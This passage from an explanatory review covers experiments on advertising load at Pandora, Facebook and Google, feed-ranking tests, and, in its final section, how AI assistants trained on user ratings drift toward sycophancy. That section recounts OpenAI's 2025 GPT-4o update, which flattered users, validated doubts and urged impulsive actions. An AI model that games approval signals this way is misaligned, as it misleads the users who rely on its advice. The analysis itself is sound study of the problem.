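The group with the heaviest ad load listened about 4.5% less than the group with the lightest but still heard roughly 75% more advertisements. The 75% is approximate because it comes from multiplying the average ad load over nearly the whole experiment by listening in the final month, and because total listening includes subscribers' hours, which have no advertisements. No plausible correction would reverse the difference. Lost listening alone was therefore far too small to make the lightest load earn more than the heaviest. For the lightest load to earn as much, each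 of its advertisements would have had to sell for about 75% more.

Across groups, one more advertisement an hour cut listening by 2.08%, with a margin of error of 0.23 points. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether, and only 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used Pandora. Goli and colleagues suggest that something outside the app, such as the length of a commute, often determines how long a session lasts. For a given number of advertisements, people slightly preferred short, frequent breaks to long ones, though the difference was statistically significant only for the number of days they listened.

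The response of Pandora's listeners to advertising load took 12 to 15 months to level off. The elasticity of listening was about 0.02 in the first month and 0.07 by the end, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated the loss by a factor of three. Even the long-run elasticity was far below 1, so at a constant price per advertisement the heavier load still brought in more revenue.

Ordinary usage data would have misled the company in the opposite direction. Advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advertisement, so people who listen for many hours run out of eligible advertisements and hear fewer per hour. This made advertising appear to reduce listening more than it did, and an analysis that followed the same listeners over time overestimated the harm nearly threefold. A manager who relied on that estimate might have cut advertising, expecting the cut to pay for itself.

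Heavier advertising also led more listeners to subscribe to Pandora's ad-free version, which then cost $4.99 a month. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners who subscribed by 0.145 percentage points, worth about 0.7 cents a month per listener, and lowered the share who listened at all in the final month by 0.34 points, more than twice as much. Goli and colleagues suggest that raising everyone's ad load might therefore be too costly, but they couldn't publish the advertising prices needed to check.

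### Facebook without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has randomly chosen 0.5% of its users to see no advertisements in their newsfeeds. People enter this group when they join Facebook and stay in it. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used the group to estimate how much advertising reduces the value of Facebook to its users. Four of the seven researchers were employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had been one during the research.

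In spring 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 users in thirteen countries. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. Meta later made the offer for real to a small random sample of those who accepted, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers used the share who refused at each price to estimate the payment that half of users would accept. It was $31.95 for users who saw no advertisements and $31.04 for those who did, a difference well within the margin of error.

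Despite this result, advertising may make the service less valuable to users, because a true difference of less than $3.18 a month, about 10% of the service's value, could easily have gone undetected. Facebook earned about $16 per user a month in the United States and Canada at the time, and about $5 in Europe. It probably earned more from advertising than the typical user lost by seeing it, although the median may not reflect a minority who dislike advertising intensely.

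The survey also missed anyone who had already left Facebook because of advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by comparing how long people with and without advertisements had been Facebook users. Those with advertisements had typically been users for 11 days longer, out of more than 11 years, which gives no sign of mass departures. But they spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those without.

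*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment that found an effect of similar size. University centres and a marketing research institute funded the experiment, which recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension on their computers. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most advertisements for some people. For others, it replaced each advertisement with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each group had its own control group.

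Hiding 82% of advertisements raised active time by 6% and the amount of content people saw by 9% over six weeks. The overall effect on engagement didn't grow over the following three months. Part of the extra content may have just replaced the hidden advertisements. About one feed item in eight had been an advertisement, so someone who viewed as many items as before would have seen roughly 12% more posts.

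Replacing the advertisements with ones meant for somebody else had a larger effect. In the long run, it reduced both the time people spent on Facebook and the amount of content they saw by 13%. Neither treatment detectably changed the payment participants wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks. The extension worked only on computers, so people could still see ordinary advertisements on their phones, which may have weakened both effects.

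### Personalised ad load

The experiments described so far varied the ad load for whole groups, but a firm can also set it separately for each user. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2024), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, studied this with a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months. They trained a model to predict how more advertising would affect each person's listening and likelihood of subscribing, then calculated what Pandora would earn by redistributing advertisements based on those predictions.

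The redistribution raised profit from subscriptions by 7% without reducing overall profit from advertising. Pandora would have had to increase advertising by more than 22% to gain as many subscribers with the same ad load for everyone. The firm gains by making the free service less pleasant for the users most likely to subscribe. Users were worse off by 2% on average, and the loss appeared to be larger for those willing to pay more.

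The earlier experiment suggests who some of these people were. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond to extra advertising by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave. Moving advertisements from younger listeners to older ones would therefore increase subscriptions and reduce departures. Younger listeners would benefit, but older ones would hear more advertisements or pay to avoid them. A floor on average satisfaction would probably not prevent this, because gains for one group can offset losses for another, as when a shop met such a floor while serving a quarter of its visitors badly.

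In the later experiment, the effect on subscriptions settled in under six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year to settle. A firm that judged a personalised scheme at six months would count almost all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

Facebook's users also see very different amounts of advertising. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that stable differences between people accounted for 67% of the daily variation in ad load, with similar shares on X and Reddit. They interpret this as consistent with platforms tailoring the amount of advertising to each user. In their model, a profit-maximising platform shows more advertisements to people who mind them less, and fewer to people whose presence attracts others. But differences in advertiser demand could produce much of the same pattern. In Pandora's experiment, for example, the amount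 of advertising people heard varied by city even within a single group, because advertisers wanted to reach some cities more than others.

### Why the results differ

| Service and change | Effect on use | Elasticity of use | Value of the service to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, fewer and better ads (Melting Pot) | About 0.4% more searches | Not published | Not measured |
| Pandora, one more ad per hour | 2.1% less listening | 0.07 | Not measured |
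| Facebook, feed with ads instead of without | 9.4% less time | About 0.09 | No detectable change |
| Facebook, 82% of ads hidden | 6% more time | Below 0.1 | No detectable change |
| Facebook, ads chosen for someone else | 13% less time | Does not apply | No detectable change |

The published elasticities are all far below 1, whether or not the firm's own staff did the research. At these values, the extra use gained by showing fewer advertisements would not have been enough to raise any of the services' advertising income. Google's search advertisers pay for clicks, so a person who keeps searching but ignores the advertisements is worth much less to Google. Pandora, by contrast, sells its audio advertisements under contracts agreed in advance, so a listener who stops paying attention may not cost it anything until advertisers notice. The experiment didn't measure whether people still responded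 to the advertisements they heard.

Google's higher charges changed the quality of advertisements as well as the quantity, because they removed the ones most likely to put people off. Pandora added or removed breaks without trying to improve the advertisements in them. The Facebook extension tested quality and quantity separately, and poorly matched advertisements reduced use by more than hiding most advertisements increased it. A firm may therefore help its users more, and at less cost, by removing bad advertisements than by reducing all advertisements equally. Pinterest's ranking of advertisements, discussed earlier, similarly produced a large gain in clicks for little lost revenue.

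In the Facebook experiments, advertising reduced use without detectably reducing the value people placed on the service. This may be because people give up the minutes they value least. Somebody who spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook may lose the last three, which were barely better than doing something else. If the two-selves model is right, the person would rather not have spent some of those minutes on Facebook at all, and an ad-free feed would lengthen sessions without making users better off.

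Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, reached a very different estimate using the same ad-free group. The researchers had worked for Meta in an antitrust case, though Meta did not fund the paper. They found that advertising reduced daily use by 2.0 minutes on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. In a separate experiment, they paid people to spend less time on each service. By comparing the two responses, they calculated that advertising reduces use as much as a charge of $0.70 a day on Facebook and $0.20 a day on Instagram would.

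Goodman and colleagues' figure of $0.70 a day comes to about $21 a month, several times the largest difference that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey could plausibly have missed. Part of the gap may arise because one figure is an average and the other a median, and because the samples differ. But Goodman and colleagues' calculation also treats the whole fall in use as a sign of annoyance. Some people leave Facebook because they clicked on an advertisement for something they wanted, which does them no harm. The direct survey is therefore the better measure of welfare, despite its imprecision. Both results imply that users gain much more from Facebook than they lose from its advertising, and Goodman and colleagues estimate the net benefit at about $3.40 a day.

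### Better for users and business?

The subtitle of Hohnhold and O'Brien's paper, "It's better for Users and Business", has become a common argument for restraint. Google's experience supports it for poor advertisements that teach people to ignore good ones, but Pandora's contradicts it over the range of ad loads tested. Goli and colleagues fitted a straight line to their Pandora results, which implies that, at a constant price per advertisement, the total number heard would keep rising until Pandora played about 26 an hour. That figure is unreliable because it is so far beyond the tested maximum of five, but the line does show that listeners leaving can't be the main reason Pandora played fewer than four.

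Goodman and colleagues give reasons why platforms stop well short of that point. If everyone sees more advertisements, some people leave, and the service becomes less useful to their friends who remain. Extra advertisements can also lower the price that advertisers will pay for each one. An experiment on 1% of users captures hardly any of these effects, because friends and advertisers barely notice it. The published elasticities may therefore understate what a platform would lose by raising the load for everyone. Pandora's results suggest that advertiser demand is limited, since the group with the heaviest load heard advertisements in only about 62% of its slots, compared with 76% for the group with the lightest.

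Better advertisements don't necessarily reduce the burden on users either. In November 2025 a US judge ruled for Meta in the antitrust case. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions* quotes his finding that Meta generally raises ad load only after its advertisements have improved, which lets it sell more without driving people away. If so, Meta keeps part of the benefit of better matching by showing more advertisements until users are about as tolerant as before.

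Gwern, a small publisher, switched banner advertisements on and off for randomly chosen two-day periods over more than nine months and measured total visits to his website. He estimated that showing them to every reader would cut traffic by 14% and bring in about $30 a month, so he removed them. Because he randomised days instead of people, his test could detect traffic lost when readers stopped sharing links with others, which most of the larger experiments would miss. However, readers in other time zones often saw advertisements on days meant to be free of them, and he had to correct for this using records of how many appeared. Even if the loss were much smaller, removing the advertisements would be reasonable for someone who values the extra readers more than $30 a month.

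Replacing advertisements with a subscription wouldn't necessarily benefit users. In a simulation of Facebook based on their experimental results, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that advertising produced about as much profit as a subscription and left users better off, because people are much more sensitive to a fee than to advertisements. When the simulated users could choose, around 17% paid for an ad-free version, and the overall results hardly changed. The simulation holds the quality of posts constant, so it leaves out any harm from choosing posts to maximise advertising revenue.

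Google's court case shows how much the slogan depends on users having an alternative. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary, the court that found Google to be a monopolist in search relied partly on an internal study, which found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Google cut its mobile advertising because users had learned to ignore it, which they could do without leaving Google, whereas they could punish poor search results only by switching to another service.

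## Ranking feeds by quality and stated preference

Social networks and video services rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, but most also adjust the ranking for quality, much as Google marks down annoying advertisements, and some predict what users would say they want. These adjustments replace some items with ones that people are less likely to click on. Whether the lost activity appears to recover depends on what the platform demotes and how long the effects are measured.

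Much of the evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents and companies' own accounts, which usually don't include margins of error. University researchers have also run independent studies in which volunteers install browser extensions that record or rearrange their feeds.

### Why engaging posts are often poor ones

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked inside large platforms, offers a simple model of why clicks and quality diverge. In the model, which appears in Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, every headline has an appeal s. Honest publishers print only true headlines, and a reader who clicks on one gains s. Dishonest publishers can invent a headline with any appeal, and a reader who clicks on it gains nothing. They crowd into the most clickable headlines until readers' growing suspicion cancels the advantage. At that point,

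chance that a headline is true = κ/s, for any s above κ

where κ is the appeal at which false headlines begin to appear. If κ is 2, every headline with an appeal below 2 is true, but only half of those with an appeal of 4 and a quarter of those with an appeal of 8. The expected gain from a click is then 2 at both levels. A filter that removed the false headlines would raise the value of clicking on the most intriguing ones from 2 to 8, which gives readers a reason to return. The model applies to factual claims, which readers can't check at a glance, and much less to jokes or pictures, which they can.

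Leaked Facebook analyses fit this account. In one from 2019, posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score low on the company's own measure of quality. In another from 2020, users more often called posts "bad for the world" if they had reached very large audiences.

Such correlations can mislead. If a platform already demotes poor posts, only the most engaging poor posts reach people's feeds. Poor quality will then correlate with high engagement among the posts people see, even if the two are unrelated across all posts. Experiments that change the ranking avoid this problem.

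### Quality terms over months and years

YouTube began to rank trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less. By three months, the loss had disappeared and they were watching more than a holdback group.

Facebook ran a similar experiment in reverse, removing many of the quality terms from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. The largest effects came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to display advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

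| Change | Early result | Later result | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time −0.5% at three weeks | Above the holdback group at three months | A YouTube executive, quoted in a 2017 book |
| Facebook removes quality terms for some users | Impressions +0.4% at one month | Lower activity at two years | A leaked document, then a journalist's 2023 book |
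| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention | The company's own account |
| Pinterest shows more of what a user already likes | More engagement | Less engagement | The company's own account |

A manager who decided after three or four weeks would have chosen the wrong version in both of the first two experiments. Together, the results are fairly strong evidence, because the companies made opposite changes and both found that the feed with more quality terms did better in the end. But neither company has published the size of the eventual gain, and companies have little reason to publicise quality terms that never produced one.

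Cunningham writes that most of Facebook's experiments on demoting clickbait, copied posts and exaggerated headlines confirmed a long-run gain in retention. He also argues that platform executives would give up much engagement for more daily users, and that teams pursue engagement because it is easier to measure. In Lawfare, people who have long worked in and studied large platforms make the related argument that engagement alone doesn't describe how these firms rank content. Both accounts come from insiders, but the experiments above are hard to explain if platforms wanted only clicks.

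YouTube's 2012 change shows that a firm can improve retention by choosing a better kind of engagement, without a survey or a quality rating. Participants in the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had also noticed that actions requiring time, effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to be more valuable for retention than quick ones.

Pinterest says, according to Social Media Today, that showing people more of what they have already searched for can raise engagement briefly but soon reduces it. Visually repetitive feeds shorten sessions and make people less likely to return. Repetition also narrows the data the ranker learns from, because people can't show interest in things they never see. Pinterest therefore adjusts the mix of the whole feed after scoring individual items. Social Media Today gives no effect sizes, so its report supports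 only the direction of the effect.

According to Fortune (2025), Pinterest redesigned its ranking to favour what users consciously choose to see again over what briefly holds their attention, and its chief executive, Bill Ready, believes that platforms can thrive this way. Pinterest's user count has grown, but many other things about the company changed in the same period, and there is no control group to show how much of the growth came from the redesign.

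There is less evidence on ranking by predicted survey answers. In a leaked 15-day test from 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this.

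### What chronological feeds show

Critics of engagement ranking often propose a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Platforms have tested this repeatedly and found that people use the service less.

| Test | Length | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 (leaked) | 10 days | Time spent −3%, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 (academic study with Meta) | 3 months | Time spent −20% |
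| Instagram, 2020 (academic study with Meta) | 3 months | Time spent −10% |
| Twitter, from 2016 (paper based on company data) | Years | About 38% fewer impressions a day |

Cunningham estimates that ranking a feed by engagement usually increases daily users by 1–9% and time spent by 10–99% in the long run.

The losses are far larger than the 0.5% that YouTube gave up for three weeks, but they don't show how much a platform would lose by ranking for user welfare. The ranked feeds in these tests used quality terms as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological versions dropped much of both. In 2020, the chronological feed raised the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In Twitter's long-running test, the rate of "marginally abusive" impressions was about 8% higher for people with the chronological feed. A chronological feed also puts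 a close friend's news below anything strangers posted more recently. Users may have left because the chronological feed was worse for them.

Part of the fall could also be time that people were glad to save. None of the four results distinguishes useful reading from time that a user would rather not have spent, which is the distinction in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and deliberate selves. The tests do show that engagement predictions contain a lot of information about what brings people back, so a firm that wants to improve welfare has good reason to keep those predictions and add other terms to them.

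### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The ranking gave more weight to predicted comments, reactions and reshares, especially between friends and relatives, and less to passive viewing.

The change slightly raised user satisfaction by the company's own measure. A leaked document on a 2018 holdback test reports a 0.5% increase in the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating. Leaked results from 2019 were weaker. Even with large samples, the effects on satisfaction with the feed, on its relevance and on whether it showed people who mattered to the user were barely statistically significant or not significant at all.

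Critics inside and outside the company focused on what the new weights rewarded. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. The formula could not distinguish quarrels from other conversations, since both produce long comment threads. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to draw comments or shares. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop said they also used different weights for political and health content.

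Facebook wanted to promote "meaningful" interactions, but its ranker could only count actions. Publishers supplied more of whatever the formula counted, which is another example of Goodhart's law. The satisfaction figure and the criticism can both be right, because the holdback test compared two groups of users who were reading posts by the same publishers. If those publishers became angrier, both groups saw the angrier posts, and comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

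### Offensive content that keeps people coming back

A quality term that demotes clickbait need not hurt a platform's business, because clickbait disappoints the people who click on it. Cunningham distinguishes clickbait from "sensitive" posts, which include nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Demoting sensitive posts often reduces retention, but platforms do it anyway, partly from principle and partly because these posts cause trouble with staff, advertisers, regulators and app stores. He estimates that content moderation often makes up around 5% of a platform's total costs, although it typically changes retention by 0.1% or less.

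Surveys don't clearly support demotion either. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Cunningham reports that platforms have often asked users about sensitive content and been disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes towards it. The two claims may be about different posts or different questions. If Cunningham is right about even some of this content, ranking for retention or by viewers' survey answers would not remove it. The case for demoting it would have to rest on harm to others, such as the targets of abuse.

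Researchers disagree about how much engagement is at stake. In an experiment before their study of advertising, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others used a browser extension to hide the most toxic 7% of Facebook content, and estimated that people then consumed 20% less content overall. Cunningham finds it odd that consumption would fall by almost three times the amount hidden, and suspects that differences in who dropped out affected the result. The 20% figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much engagement a platform would lose.

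### An audit of Twitter

Outside researchers can't easily run a two-year holdback, but they can ask people about the posts a ranker chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

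| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

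Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking generally goes against what users want. But the political tweets it selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and users wanted them less. This supports weighting political posts differently from other posts.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets shown to a person a score of 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, which was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking.

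Almost all of the reduction, though, came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. As a simplified example, suppose a reader sees six hostile tweets, three attacking their own party and three attacking the other. If the reader rejects the attacks on their own party and welcomes the rest, the new feed halves the hostility but keeps only the attacks the reader agrees with.

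Many tweets had the same score, and the simulation originally broke these ties at random. When the researchers broke them in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer tilted further towards the reader's own side. A firm using this rule would be adding its own judgement, but only where the user had expressed no preference between two tweets.

The tilt towards the reader's own political side may not be a general property of stated preference. Milli and colleagues cite work on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced the bias towards people of the reader's own race or religion. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be more a considered choice than a reflex. The simulated feed could also draw only on their pool of tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking, and that pool may have contained few courteous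 tweets from opponents. Nobody used the simulated feed, so its effect on retention is unknown. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Letting people choose the values

Asking users about one tweet at a time doesn't scale, so researchers have tried asking them for general principles. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 19 basic values from psychology, such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value. The user sets a positive or negative weight for every value, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of these ratings.

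Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which people saw their own X feed without labels, once in its usual order and once ranked by their chosen values. People could tell which was which, although it became harder as they combined more values. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.06, which means they put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, against 50% for unrelated rankings. A platform that switched entirely to the values ranking would therefore discard nearly all the information in its engagement order, and the tests of chronological feeds suggest that this could reduce engagement. The experiments tested whether people recognised their values in the feed, which the method requires, but not whether they were better off or came back more often.

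In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable posts in a mock feed. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, participants made one they considered better and more satisfying than a version designed for engagement. They valued accuracy and diversity but, even when asked to think about values, kept some entertaining posts. The study can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because it excluded people without one. Participants may also have judged their feeds more favourably because they made them themselves.

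### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of alternative feeds ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternative ranking to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The team chose two of the alternatives itself and three through a competition.

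| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Not significant |
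| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on matching topics from 95 credible sources | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval shows how such a ranker can score a post without favouring one side. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable and interesting the average Republican and the average Democrat would find it. The score was

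score = the lower of the two ratings

and a post needed at least 3. A post with ratings of 5 and 2 therefore failed, while one with ratings of 3 and 4 passed, although the total is the same. In an ordinary weighted sum, enthusiasm on one side could have made up for dislike on the other.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankers. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points, equal to roughly two and a half years' growth in the United States, where the gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year. The difference between individuals is still very small, since if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than one with the ordinary feed about 50.8%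 of the time.

The study had ten main outcomes, so one false positive would be unsurprising, but similar work has found an effect in the same direction. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts down in people's X feeds for ten days and narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. By contrast, the 2020 tests on Facebook and Instagram found no effect from chronological feeds, from fewer reshared posts or from fewer posts by like-minded sources. A 2026 experiment in *Nature* that switched people between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds also left affective polarisation unchanged. Selecting for particular content seems to reduce polarisation more than removing the algorithm does.

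Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X. Stray and colleagues have no explanation for the pattern, but conclude that platforms are not all on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business. The result for X supports this if more time is good for X's business. The paper's subtitle, "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement", overstates the result for Facebook and Reddit, where engagement fell, though only by seconds a day.

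Users' reported experiences worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that asked about meaningful connections, useful information, upsetting content and content that was bad for the world. Two rankers, Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), accounted for most of the decline. Well-being and knowledge of the news didn't measurably change. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the rankers needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is "kind of a downer".

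One of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation also made people's experience worse. A firm would accept this trade-off if it counted lower polarisation as part of user welfare, but not if it relied on satisfaction surveys. It could avoid the choice by using Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarisation with no significant harm to reported experience and without adding or removing posts.

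The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the study recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use there. They still saw ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effects. The extension also rearranged only the first few dozen posts on a page. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the rankers, so the comparison is fair for those who stayed, but people willing to keep such software for months may not resemble the rest of a platform's users. The six-month length is a strength because it outlasts the novelty of a changed feed. The project's summary calls the effects permanent, but the experiment shows only that they can last while the altered ranking stays on, since nobody measured what happened after it stopped.

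### Why broad satisfaction hardly moves

These experiments fit the earlier finding that ranking changes hardly affect answers to broad survey questions. Life satisfaction depends mostly on health, work and relationships, and people's opinion of a platform depends on its ranking, features and reputation, and on their friends.

Facebook's 0.5% gain in top satisfaction ratings shows how small an effect a test may need to detect. Suppose 30% of users normally give the top rating. A 0.5% relative increase would raise that share to 30.15%, and a simple comparison would need about 1.5 million answers per group to detect the difference reliably. If the leaked figure instead means half a percentage point, the test would need 134,000 answers per group, which is still more than most firms can collect.

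An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a change improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for a vulnerable 10% of users and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 40,000 answers per group. A firm that could identify the vulnerable users in advance would need only 400 answers from them in each group. In a version of this idea, YouTube has worked on a recommender designed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it. Workshop participants disagreed about how often effects differ this much between groups, and some thought it was rare.

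Larger samples don't help a test detect effects that reach both of its groups. Suppose a new ranking directly raises satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, but once every feed uses it, publishers switch to angrier posts that lower everyone's satisfaction by 0.03. A test on 1% of users shows a gain of 0.01, because publishers have little reason to change their posts for 1% of their audience. A holdback, which keeps some users on the old ranking after the launch, shows the same gain because those users also see the angrier posts. The net effect is a fall in satisfaction of 0.02. To detect it, a platform would have to compare communities that share few publishers, such as countries that receive the change at different times.

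The hidden effect can also be a benefit. Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to do more good across a whole platform than in their experiment, because less polarised people share less polarising material and because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write for both sides. That is plausible but untested, and Facebook's experience in 2018 shows that publishers can respond in ways its designers did not want. User surveys of any size also miss affected people who never open the app, such as a voter whose neighbours have grown angrier or the target of a rumour.

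## AI assistants trained on user approval

Companies that run feeds and online shops usually optimise for user behaviour first and add a satisfaction signal later. Companies that make AI assistants train them partly on people's judgements of their answers, so the objective includes satisfaction from the start. Their experience is therefore a test of whether including satisfaction in the objective is enough to protect users.

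### How ratings become a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model first learns from a large set of good answers. It then writes responses to prompts, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. As in a shop's ranking formula, the relative weights of these signals determine how the system behaves.

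Evidence of what users like comes partly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Another source is the preference comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that indirect feedback of this kind saves the system from having to wait for a person's score at every step. Engineers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

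chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the same function as in Kuaishou's questionnaire model. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

If people slightly prefer answers that flatter them, training can turn the preference into a strong habit. In a common version of the method, a parameter β limits how far the model may move from its starting point, and the ideal result of training is

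new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × exp(r/β)

Suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer, and people pick the flattering one in 55% of comparisons. The difference in reward is only 0.2, but at β = 0.1 the trained model gives the flattering answer 88% of the time.

Users also rate answers too early. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that standard methods collect feedback at the time of the conversation, which can mislead when an answer's consequences come later. For example, someone who asks whether to confront a colleague rates the advice before the confrontation.

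### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

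The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two separate changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.1 ahead, but the two together put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead, so testing each change separately wouldn't reveal the problem. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

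Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the company was judging the model partly by the same signal it had just added to the training. A guardrail on user satisfaction would therefore not have stopped the update. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy.

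Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, for some updates, a trial phase with volunteers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI did not specify in either post how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how much weight it would get.

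### Manipulation aimed at a few users

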